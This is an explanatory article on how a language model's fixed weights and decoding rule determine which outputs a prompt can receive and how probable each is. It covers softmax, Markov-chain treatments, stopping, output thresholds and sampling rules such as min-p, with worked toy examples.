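# How a language model's weights determine the outputs it can produce for a prompt

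## How a language model turns a prompt into text

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every unit of text that could come next. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants are set by training on huge collections of text rather than by a programmer. Each run of the model gives probabilities for only one next unit, so the system produces essays, computer code and conversation by choosing a unit, adding it to the text and running the model again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the practice of sampling text from a model back to Claude Shannon in 1948. Most systems in use today write from left to right, but some designs, such as diffusion models, work on a whole block of text at once.

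### Tokens, vocabulary and context window

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, each often a word or part of one, and its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which finds the most common pair of adjacent symbols in a body of text, replaces it with a new symbol, and repeats. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) give a small example in *Large Language Models*. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is now "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede", so eight letters have become three tokens. On ordinary English, the procedure usually makes common words single tokens and splits rarer words into pieces.

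Vocabularies have grown quickly. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) has 201,088 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B (2026) has 248,320, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026).

The prompt is the text that a model starts from. It usually contains more than the user's question, because the company that runs a chatbot puts a system prompt first, a standing set of instructions that the user does not see. Jurafsky and Martin give the length of the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as 1,700 words. Documents that a search tool fetches are also added to the prompt as tokens. The prompt and the answer so far must fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens that the model can take into account at once. The smallest Llama 2 model had a window of 4,096 tokens, or several pages,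 while DeepSeek's model card for V4 lists a window of 1 million tokens.

### Weights, logits and softmax

Weights, also called parameters, are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 21 billion for gpt-oss-20b. Kimi K3, the largest model with downloadable weights as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Only about 104 billion of those are used to compute any one token, because the network sends each token through just 16 of its 896 blocks, called experts. The number of weights depends little on the size of the vocabulary. Meta's OPT models range from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and all of them use the same 50,272 tokens.

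The model first replaces each token in the context with its embedding, a list of numbers stored in the weights. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier positions into every position, in proportions that depend on the text, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The final output at the last position is the hidden state, a single list of numbers that represents the whole context. Its length is the model's width, which is 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. None of these steps is random, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) treats the hidden state as a deterministic function of the weights and the tokens in the window.

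The output layer turns the hidden state into one score per token. Engineers call these scores logits. If *h* is the hidden state and *W* is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, the logits are

z = Wh

so the logit of a token is its row of *W* multiplied, entry by entry, with the hidden state and summed. (Some models add a constant for each token.) In gpt-oss-20b the table has 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns, about 579 million weights in all.

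Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. Take a toy model with just three tokens, "cold", "very" and a marker for the end of the answer, and let the prompt be "The lake is". Suppose that the logits come out as 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Division gives probabilities of about 0.665 for "cold", 0.245 for "very" and 0.090 for the end marker. These three numbers are the next-token distribution for this prompt.

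The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logits had been 102, 101 and 100, the probabilities would have been the same, because the common factor cancels in the division. A token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.718 times as probable, whatever the other logits are. Kadav and colleagues rely on this cancellation when they subtract the same list of numbers from every row of *W*, which shifts all the logits equally and leaves every prediction unchanged.

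### The generation loop and the chain rule

The program that runs the model uses a decoding rule to pick a token from the distribution. The rule may always take the most probable token, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before a random draw, the program often sharpens or flattens the probabilities with a temperature setting, or truncates the distribution by removing the least probable tokens. The program then appends the chosen token to the context and runs the model on the longer text, which produces a new hidden state, new logits and a new distribution for picking the next token. This repeats until the rule picks the end marker or the answer reaches a maximum length.

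Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the first turn of the loop with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the rule picks "all", the next distribution is for the text "So long and thanks for all". The model treats its own output exactly as it treats the prompt, which Krishnamurthy describes as simply the first part of the sequence. An unlikely token, once picked, therefore affects all the text that follows, because every later distribution is conditioned on it.

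The weights do not change while the model turns a prompt into text, even when the prompt contains worked examples that improve the answers, an effect researchers call in-context learning. In Jurafsky and Martin's account, only the context and the numbers that pass through the network change.

The probability of a whole answer follows from the chain rule of probability. It is the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end:

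P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(x_T | prompt, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

In a complete answer, the last factor in the product is the probability of the end marker. The model uses the same weights to compute every factor. Baptista and colleagues explain that developers use one set of weights for all positions because a separate set for each of ten thousand or more positions would need far more data to train and far more memory to store.

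The product can be drawn as a tree. *Probabilistic Language Tries* (Magarshak, 2026) defines one in which each node is a text and each branch is a token that could come next, labeled with its probability. For a given prompt, the tree starts at the prompt, and each answer is a path through it.

In the lake example, suppose the program stops after at most two tokens. Suppose also that after "cold" the model gives logits of 3 to the end marker, 1 to "very" and 0 to "cold", and that after "very" it gives 3 to "cold", 1 to "very" and 0 to the end marker. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The tree then has seven leaves.

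| Path after "The lake is" | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| end marker at once | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| cold, end marker | 0.665 × 0.844 | 0.561 |
| cold, very | 0.665 × 0.114 | 0.076 |
| cold, cold | 0.665 × 0.042 | 0.028 |
| very, cold | 0.245 × 0.844 | 0.207 |
| very, very | 0.245 × 0.114 | 0.028 |
| very, end marker | 0.245 × 0.042 | 0.010 |

The seven probabilities sum to 1. The three leaves under "cold" sum to 0.665, the probability of "cold" itself, and the same holds under "very", because each further step divides a branch's probability among its continuations.

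Real trees have the same form but are far too large to write down. With gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary, two tokens already allow about 40 billion paths, and three allow about 8 × 10¹⁵. Individual long answers also tend to have very small probabilities. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. The weights define the tree implicitly, so the computer never stores it. Each run of the model computes the branches at one node.

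### Base models and post-training

The weights get their values in stages. The first stage, and usually the longest, is pretraining, in which the model reads text written by people and produces a probability distribution for the next token at each position. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the lake example, the penalty is 0.41 if the text continues with "cold" and 2.41 if it ends there. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. Repeating this over a large corpus (about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models) produces a base model.

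A base model continues text, and it may or may not answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the year 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, names Bush in a sentence, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

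Post-training means all such training after pretraining. Lambert describes three main methods. Instruction tuning continues next-token training, but on examples of requests with good responses. Preference fine-tuning makes whole responses more probable when people, or a model trained on people's judgements, rate them above the alternatives. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, for example in mathematics or coding, and makes the successful attempts more probable. The computation required varies a good deal. For DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain the underlying model. Lambert reports that the scale of post-training has since grown dramatically.

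All three methods work by changing the weights. A post-trained model still produces text with the same loop as its base model.

### Parameter space, trained model and outputs

A model with 21 billion weights is a list of 21 billion numbers. The parameter space is the set of all such lists that the architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections, could hold. Almost all of them would produce gibberish. Each list θ defines a function from texts to next tokens, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines the full range of an architecture as the set of functions given by all possible values of θ. Training selects one point in the parameter space, which Baptista and colleagues write as θ*. Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B are different points in the same space. The outputs are texts, and the trained point gives each of them a probability for a particular prompt.

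A model with a single weight *w* illustrates the distinction. Its logits after "The lake is" are 2*w* for "cold", *w* for "very" and 0 for the end marker. Its parameter space is the real number line. At *w* = 1, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, in that order. At *w* = 0, each is one third. At *w* = −1, they are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, so the end marker is most likely. If training ends at *w* = 1, that number is the trained model. Sampling from it a thousand times produces a variety of texts but doesn't change *w*.

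The word "can" causes much confusion. Someone who says that a language model can write a sonnet in Latin may mean that some setting of the weights would produce one, that this trained model produces one for some prompt, or that one is among the model's possible answers to the prompt at hand. The third meaning implies the first two, but they don't imply the third.

The claim under examination is that the weights of a trained model, a single point in parameter space, fix its possible behaviours. On this view, once training has ended, the weights give every token in the vocabulary a probability after every text that fits in the context window. Together with a decoding rule, they therefore determine which answers each prompt can receive and how probable each answer is, before anyone enters a prompt. Running the model picks one path through a tree of possible texts. Chance can affect which path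 it picks, and a different prompt starts from a different place in the tree, but the possible paths and their probabilities stay the same as long as the weights and the decoding rule do.

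## Why fixed weights fix the possible transitions

The claim can be stated exactly using Markov chains. A Markov chain is a process that moves at random from one state to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A simple board game with dice is one if the odds of landing on each square next depend only on where the piece is now. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved that any language model that writes from left to right and ends in a softmax is equivalent to a Markov chain, whatever its internal design. Their proof takes the whole text in the context window as the state, because the probabilities for the next token can depend on all of that text.

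### The transition matrix

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a window of *K* tokens. The states of the chain are all the texts with between 1 and *K* tokens. A transition adds one token to the end of the text and, if the text already fills the window, drops the first token. The transition matrix is a table of probabilities with one row and one column for every state. The row for a text contains the model's next-token probabilities for that text, each in the column for the text that the token would lead to. Every other entry is zero.

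A very small case has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. There are 2 texts of one token, 4 of two and 8 of three, which makes 14 states and a matrix of 14 × 14 = 196 entries. Each text has exactly two successors. From 01 the chain can move to 010 or 011, and from 011, where the window is already full, it can move to 110 or 111. So 28 entries are non-zero, one seventh of the table. In general, Zekri and colleagues give the non-zero share as

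(T − 1) / (T^K − 1)

which is 1/7 for *T* = 2 and *K* = 3. The formula comes from a simple count. Each row has *T* non-zero entries, and the table has T(T^K − 1)/(T − 1) columns.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built a model with this vocabulary and window in a 2023 notebook. *GPT 是如何工作的* ("How GPT works"; ArthurChiao, 2023) translates the notebook into Chinese and includes the code and its output. The model has 12,656 weights, which start as random numbers. Karpathy trained it for 50 steps on the sequence 111101111011110. The table gives the probability of a 1 after three of the eight full-length texts.

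| Text in the window | What follows it in the training sequence | Probability of 1 with random weights | Probability of 1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | always 1 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 111 | 1 half the time | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 000 | the text never occurs | 0.50 | about 0.75 |

Both settings of the weights give a complete set of transitions, including a row for 000, which never appeared in training. Training still moved the probabilities in that row far from even odds, because the weights it adjusted for other texts also produce the probabilities for 000.

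However, the weights determine only the sizes of the matrix's non-zero entries. The vocabulary and the window determine their positions, which would be the same in any other model with two tokens and a window of three. Researchers in reinforcement learning often separate the two in their notation. *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes generation as a decision process in which the model selects a token and then moves to the longer text with probability 1. In that description, the weights affect only the selection, whereas Zekri and colleagues combine the selection and the move in a single random step.

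The program uses the same weights for every token, so the matrix doesn't change during an answer. *Transformers as Markov processes*, a blog post for philosophers, derives this property, called time-homogeneity, from the fixed parameters. It also describes an alternative in which the states are single tokens and the model is a chain of order *K*, meaning that the next state depends on the last *K* states. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) converts this version into an ordinary chain by padding short texts with a blank token so that every state has the same length.

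A real model's matrix is too large to write out. Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries for OpenAI's GPT-3 at about 10⁹⁶³², against 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. Most of these entries belong to texts that no one would ever write. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* estimates that the number of realistic contexts grows as T × b^(K−1), where *T* is the vocabulary size, *K* is the context length, and *b* is the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Even if *b* were only 10, GPT-3 would have about 10²⁰⁵² realistic contexts. Its 175 billion weights can't store a separate value for each, so they work as a formula that computes any row on demand, and changing one weight can alter an enormous number of rows. Karpathy's network, by contrast, has 12,656 weights for eight full-length rows.

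### What happens in the long run

Zekri and colleagues also trained a small GPT-style model on a sequence of 40 binary digits, in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even. This gave 37 training examples. They then ran the model on every possible text of one to three digits to obtain the full 14 × 14 matrix.

The full matrix can be used to calculate what would happen if the model kept writing forever. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities of every two-step move, and higher powers give the probabilities of longer moves. Zekri and colleagues proved that all the rows of these powers approach the same list of probabilities, which they call the stationary distribution. The prompt therefore stops affecting the probabilities in the long run. After *K* steps, the window contains only tokens that the model added, and because every token always has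 some chance of being selected, any full window can eventually follow any other. In the toy model, the stationary distribution was almost uniform over the texts from the training data.

The chain took about 300 steps to settle at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2 it hadn't settled after a million. The program divides the logits by the temperature, which changes how often the chain makes an unusual move. Suppose the odds of the right digit are 99 to 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 they fall to about 10 to 1, and the chain makes an unusual move roughly every eleven steps. At 0.2 they rise to 99⁵ to 1, or about 9.5 billion to 1, so a million steps would probably contain no unusual move. The digits would repeat the same short cycle, which would still depend on where the chain started.

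These results say little about the answers that people get from a chatbot. For one thing, the guarantee is extremely weak for a real model. Zekri and colleagues bound the distance from the stationary distribution after *n* steps by

(1 − 2δ)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where δ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in *K* steps. There are T^K full windows, and their probabilities sum to 1, so δ is at most 1/T^K. For the smallest Llama 2 model, with 32,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, that is about 10⁻¹⁸⁴⁵³, and the bound guarantees nothing within any number of steps that a computer could run. (Zekri and colleagues plug in 10⁻⁶ when they compare the toy with larger models, which is far too high for any of them.) The real chain may settle sooner, but the bound gives no reason to think so.

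More importantly, answers stop, but in the chain of Zekri and colleagues the end marker is an ordinary token and text continues after it. In *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models*, Bradley and Vigneaux (2025) treat the end marker as an absorbing state, which the chain can enter but never leave, and they also stop the process at a maximum length. For a given prompt, the possible end points are then all the texts that begin with the prompt and either finish with the end marker or reach the maximum length. Bradley and Vigneaux prove that their probabilities sum to 1, as those of the seven leaves do in the lake example. Every end point contains the prompt, so where the chain ends always depends on the prompt.

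Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that language models built on the transformer, the standard design with attention layers, stop with probability 1 even without a maximum length. A model can fail to stop even if the end marker has a positive probability at every step. In their example of a simple network, that probability is 1/(eᵗ + 1) after *t* tokens, so it falls from 0.50 to 0.27 to 0.12 and keeps shrinking so fast that the network stops with a probability of only about 0.70. If the probability shrinks like 1/(t + 1) instead, the network stops with probability 1. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a general condition for stopping, which is that the end marker's probability must stay above some lower bound that depends only on the length of the text, and these bounds must have an infinite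 sum. A model with a finite window meets this condition because it can encounter only finitely many windows, so the end marker's lowest probability among them is above zero.

### Semiotic physics

An informal version of the same idea predates the proof. In 2022 a writer known as janus proposed simulator theory, which separates the simulator (the model running in its loop) from the simulacra (the characters and scenes that appear in the text). The theory likens the model to a set of physical laws and a character in its output to a person living under them. A single character is therefore poor evidence about the model. A commenter in the later discussion pointed out that meeting one person who is bad at mathematics doesn't show that good mathematicians are physically impossible.

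A seminar on the theory led Jan K to publish an essay on "semiotic physics" on the Alignment Forum in January 2023. The essay borrows terms from the study of dynamical systems. The sequence of tokens so far is a trajectory, and the transition rule is the function that assigns a probability to every possible next token given that trajectory. An attractor sequence is a continuation that barely changes when the prompt changes slightly, as when several paraphrases of an instruction lead to much the same answer. In a chaotic sequence, small changes to the prompt lead to very different continuations. An absorbing sequence is one that the model can't easily get out of, such as a long repetition.

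The main illustration is a coin-flip experiment with ada, an early OpenAI model. Jan K set the probability of every token except 0 and 1 to zero and treated the output as a series of tosses. The series ended in 0 far more often than in 1, and each toss depended on the earlier ones. With a fair coin, each further toss halves the probability of a particular series. Ada's most likely series was a row of zeros, and its probability fell much more slowly, because after four or five identical tokens the model gave another of the same token a probability of almost 1. This makes the row of zeros an absorbing sequence, and the weights alone account for it.

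The mathematics in the first version was wrong, and readers' objections led to a revision in February. The first proposition stated that the probability of a particular sequence always falls towards zero as the sequence gets longer. Readers objected that a row of zeros is a counterexample if each further zero is certain. Another commenter noted that a softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, but that an infinite product of numbers below 1 can still be positive. For instance, if the probability of another zero after *n* zeros is 1 − 1/(n + 1)², an endless row of zeros has a probability of one half. The same arithmetic explains why the network of Du and colleagues sometimes never stops. Jan K corrected the proposition by assuming that token probabilities stay below some fixed number less than 1, which a finite window guarantees.

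The second proposition has a deeper problem because its revised form uses only the single most likely route to estimate the total probability of reaching a given token by any route after many steps. One reader had already objected that the total can be much larger than its largest term, as it is for the fair coin in the essay's own experiment. Of the 1,024 possible series of ten tosses, 512 end in heads. Each of these has a probability of about 0.001, but together they have a probability of one half. The proof leaves out the number of routes, which can grow as fast as the probability of each one shrinks. A language model can therefore give a kind of answer very often even when every individual answer of that kind is rare.

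Some readers also argued that the state should be the whole text rather than the latest token. Jan K kept the token as the state to simplify the mathematics and better match geometric intuition. Both versions are workable, but only using the whole text as the state gives an ordinary Markov chain.

### Full support and the threshold ε

A softmax never produces 0 or 1, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive. Zekri and colleagues use this fact in their proof. In exact arithmetic and with unrestricted sampling, every token therefore has some chance of coming next after any text. By the chain rule, a string's probability is the product of these chances, so every string up to the maximum length has a probability above zero after any prompt.

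This holds for any finite weights. In the one-weight version of the lake example, setting *w* to 50 gives the end marker a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is still positive. In a larger model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and logits that never differ by more than 30, every token has a probability of at least about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, and every 100-token answer has a probability of at least about 10⁻¹⁷⁷³.

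If "possible" means "has a probability above zero", the vocabulary, the prompt and the maximum length determine which outputs are possible. The weights determine only how the total probability of 1 is spread over those outputs. A trained model therefore has the same possible outputs as a network with random weights and the same vocabulary. Bradley and Vigneaux define their set of theoretically possible outputs this way, and they note that it includes outputs of negligible probability.

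To say something useful about a model's possible outputs, one has to exclude the negligible ones. A truncating decoding rule does this during generation. Otherwise one can choose a threshold. For a given prompt *x*, decoding rule and number ε above zero, the **output set at threshold ε** contains every complete output whose probability is at least ε:

O_ε(x) = { y : P(y | x) ≥ ε }

An output is complete if it finishes with the end marker or reaches the maximum length. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the set can have at most 1/ε members. In the lake example, which has a two-token limit, the set at ε = 0.1 contains only "cold" and "very cold". It has four members at 0.05, six at 0.02, and all seven at 0.005.

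This set changes with the weights, unlike the support. Suppose the one-weight model writes a single token and ε = 0.2. The set contains "cold" and "very" at *w* = 1, "very" and the end marker at *w* = −1, and all three at *w* = 0. In this sense, training makes some outputs possible and others impossible.

A sensible value of ε depends on how often the model will run. An output with probability *p* appears on average *Np* times in *N* attempts. In ArthurChiao's translation, Karpathy warns that a large deployment without truncation could eventually produce a harmful computer command unless the command's probability is extremely small, for example below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. That threshold is much stricter than necessary. A service that gave a trillion answers a day for a century would give about 4 × 10¹⁶ answers, and a command with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ per answer would have less than one chance in 2,000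 of ever appearing.

The threshold works well for short answers but badly for long ones. Twenty tosses of a fair coin have 1,048,576 possible results, each with a probability just under one in a million, so at ε = 10⁻⁶ the output set is empty even though the tosses always produce some result. An essay prompt has the same problem on a larger scale. For long outputs, it's usually better to find the probability that the answer has some property, such as containing a correct proof, by adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that have it.

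### Two objections

A sceptic can reply that the claim is true by definition. A language model is a function from texts to next-token probabilities, and its weights specify that function, so fixed weights give fixed probabilities. Calling the result a Markov chain adds little, since any process becomes one if its state includes enough of its history.

No experiment on an ordinary language model could refute the claim that the same weights and the same text give the same probabilities for the next token, apart from small arithmetic errors. A person who hears the same question twice remembers the first time, but a language model gives the same probabilities both times if the first exchange is no longer in the context, because tokens that have dropped out of the context window don't affect the output. The claim depends on how engineers build these systems, though, and it would be false of a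 system that updated its weights during a conversation.

A network's weights can produce only some of the possible transition matrices. A table with 10⁹⁶³² free entries could represent any behaviour, but a network with 175 billion weights can't, and its output layer alone rules out some combinations of probabilities. We need mathematics and experiments to find out which behaviours the network can't produce, and which ones change together when a weight changes, because the definition of a language model doesn't determine either.

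The other objection is that the view explains nothing. Physicists study dynamical systems because simple rules often produce complicated motion, and the theory connects the two. A language model's rule is itself complicated, since it takes billions of numbers to specify, and the text it produces isn't obviously more complex. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer should therefore look inside the network rather than at the paths its text takes.

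The objection seems correct as a point about explanation, and Jan K largely concedes it. The essay says that a language model's transition rule is probably far more complex than that of physics, and that semiotic physics can't yet explain in detail why a model writes one completion rather than another. The claim about weights is only that the weights and the decoding rule determine the probability of each answer, which can be true even if nobody understands how. The objection is also weaker for reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Part of their computation happens in the text, so the path matters more than it did for ada.

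### Tokens from users and tools

The matrix covers only the tokens the model adds. In a conversation, the user also adds tokens, and a model working as an agent receives search results, files and error messages. Karpathy's notebook, in ArthurChiao's translation, gives the example of Microsoft's Bing, which passes the contents of web searches to the model, and warns that the analysis quickly fails once such outside input arrives. A commenter on Jan K's essay raised a similar difficulty, using a story about a princess in a blue dress that the user suddenly calls red.

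The matrix still applies when a user adds text to a conversation, as long as the new text fits in the window. The extended text is one of the states on the list, and the weights already give it a row of probabilities. The weights fix how likely each reply is given everything before it, but not how likely the whole conversation is, because they don't give the probability that the user will type those words. Someone who chooses the inputs carefully can also steer the model towards outputs that it would otherwise almost never produce. For example, a single web page in the search results can move the text to a state that the model would hardly ever have reached through its own sampling.

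## How sampling decides which continuations can appear

The same weights can produce very different text from the same prompt if the decoding rule changes. Some settings only change how often each answer comes up, while others give many answers a probability of exactly zero.

### Greedy choice and temperature

The simplest rule is greedy choice, which takes the token with the highest logit at every step. In the lake example, the first logits are 2 for "cold", 1 for "very" and 0 for the end marker, so the rule takes "cold". At the next step it takes the end marker. Every run therefore gives the answer "cold", while plain sampling gives it 56% of the time.

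Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because it picks the most probable token at each step without accounting for what follows. Suppose one opening token has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely answers, while another has a probability of 0.4 and leads to just one. Greedy decoding picks the 0.6 token and produces an answer with a probability of 0.06, although the answer that begins with the other token has a probability of 0.4.

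Greedy decoding also hides how close the alternatives were in probability, because it chooses a token with a probability of 0.51 as reliably as one with 0.99. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a true-or-false example in which the expected score rises from 2/3 to 3/4 when greedy decoding replaces sampling. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, but greedy decoding is right every time on questions where the correct token is more likely, even if only slightly, and wrong every time on the rest.

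Temperature is a positive number *T* by which the program divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_V/T))

At *T* = 0.5, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At *T* = 2, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities are about 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature. As *T* approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. A program can't divide by zero, so it chooses greedily when the temperature is set to 0. As *T* grows, all the tokens approach equal probability, and the weights have less influence on the text.

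Temperature changes how likely each token is but leaves every token possible. It can still change the output drastically. Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, had two small models continue the opening of *Moby-Dick* at great length with no truncation. Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated a phrase about devouring a man, a whale and a ship at a temperature of 0.1, and Phi-3-Mini wrote gibberish at 2.8. In both models, the repetition stopped abruptly when the temperature reached about 0.8. An earlier study of GPT-2 put the change at 0.1, so the exact temperature is uncertain and may well be different for large models and short answers.

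### Top-k, top-p and min-p

A truncating rule keeps a set *S* of tokens and gives all the others a probability of zero. It then divides the probabilities in *S* by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of pⱼ over all j in S)

The common rules differ only in how they choose *S*.

- Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, takes tokens from the most probable downwards and stops as soon as their probabilities add up to at least *p*.
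- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least p_base × p_max, where p_max is the probability of the top token and p_base is a setting, often 0.05 or 0.1.

In the lake example at temperature 1, top-p with *p* = 0.9 keeps "cold", at 0.665, and then "very", which brings the total past 0.9 to 0.910. It drops the end marker and rescales the two remaining probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269. Top-k with *k* = 2 gives the same result. Min-p with a base of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.0665 and keeps the end marker, but a base of 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.133 and removes the end marker.

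The main weakness of top-k is that it keeps the same number of tokens whether the probability is concentrated on one token or spread over many. Top-p and min-p both adapt the number, in different ways. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024), which introduced min-p, gives the example of a prompt that defines a rainbow and breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". "Light" has a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3, where "sunlight" has 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. At temperature 3, top-p at 0.9 still allows "water" and many less likely tokens, because it needs them to reach 90%. Min-p with a base of 0.1 has a threshold of 3.44%, so it keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

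The difference between temperature and truncation is easiest to see in complete answers. The table applies four rules to the lake example at both steps of the tree.

| Path after "The lake is" | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end marker at once | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.186 | 0 |
| cold, end marker | 0.561 | 0.849 | 0.318 | 0.644 |
| cold, very | 0.076 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.087 |
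| cold, cold | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0 |
| very, cold | 0.207 | 0.115 | 0.193 | 0.237 |
| very, very | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| very, end marker | 0.010 | 0.0003 | 0.043 | 0 |

All seven answers remain possible after every change of temperature, but only four remain possible under top-p. Top-p removes 9% of the probability at the first step and about 4% at the second. The four remaining answers had a combined probability of 0.910 × 0.958, or 0.872, before truncation.

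These cuts compound over a long answer. If a rule removes 1% of the probability at every step, plain sampling has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of writing 100 tokens that the rule permits. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.004%. The rule therefore makes nearly every long text that plain sampling would have produced impossible, even though it forbids only unlikely tokens. It also scales up the probabilities of the remaining tokens at each step, so a permitted answer of 1,000 tokens becomes about 23,000 times as probable as it was before truncation.

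Truncation may still improve the text, because the output layer can't represent every distribution and may give poor tokens too much probability. However, truncation uses only the probabilities, so it excludes unlikely good answers as well as unlikely bad ones.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p gives better and more varied text than the older rules, especially at high temperatures. Their results for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show this pattern in the percentages of correct answers.

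| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.56 | 36.09 | 35.18 |
| 1.0 | 17.51 | 27.67 | 30.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 18.42 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Min-p clearly helps at a temperature of 1.5, where top-p's score has collapsed. But top-p at 0.7 has the best score in the table, and min-p's lead is largest at a temperature where min-p scores much lower than it does at 0.7. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question, min-p scored 24.55% at temperature 3 and top-p scored 0.46%. Min-p kept the model writing recognisable answers, but they were no more accurate than guessing, which would score about 25%.

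Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that it didn't support the claims made for min-p. The original study had asked people to rate texts for quality and diversity, but its analysis left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the total. With those ratings included, min-p was significantly ahead in five of twelve comparisons, and in one after a correction for the number of tests. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second human study, in which min-p led only at settings where its ratings were lower than at other settings.

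Schaeffer and colleagues also ran GSM8K on nine models, each in a base and a post-trained version, at 31 temperatures and with up to six settings of each sampling rule. They made the same number of attempts to find the best settings for every rule. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post with the same title that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p was better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two post-trained Gemma 2 models.

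In a revision of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing rules at fixed temperatures, arguing that users often choose one and keep it. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone who has to sample at a temperature of 1.5 should probably use min-p, while someone who can choose the temperature would gain little from it. The large sweep covers only problems with a single right answer, so it doesn't show whether min-p helps with fiction, where variety matters more. The human ratings are relevant to fiction, but they support min-p only weakly.

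Under min-p, a token survives if its logit is within *T* × ln(1/p_base) of the top logit, so with a base of 0.1 the permitted gap is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 6.9 at temperature 3. A higher temperature therefore lets in more tokens and also makes the unlikely ones more probable. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues criticise top-k, top-p and min-p for extreme sensitivity to temperature, and propose choosing the set from relative logits instead. A program can instead truncate before applying the temperature, and then the temperature has no effect on which tokens survive. Published comparisons of "min-p at temperature 2" may therefore refer to different rules. Nguyen and colleagues changed the order between their two human studies.

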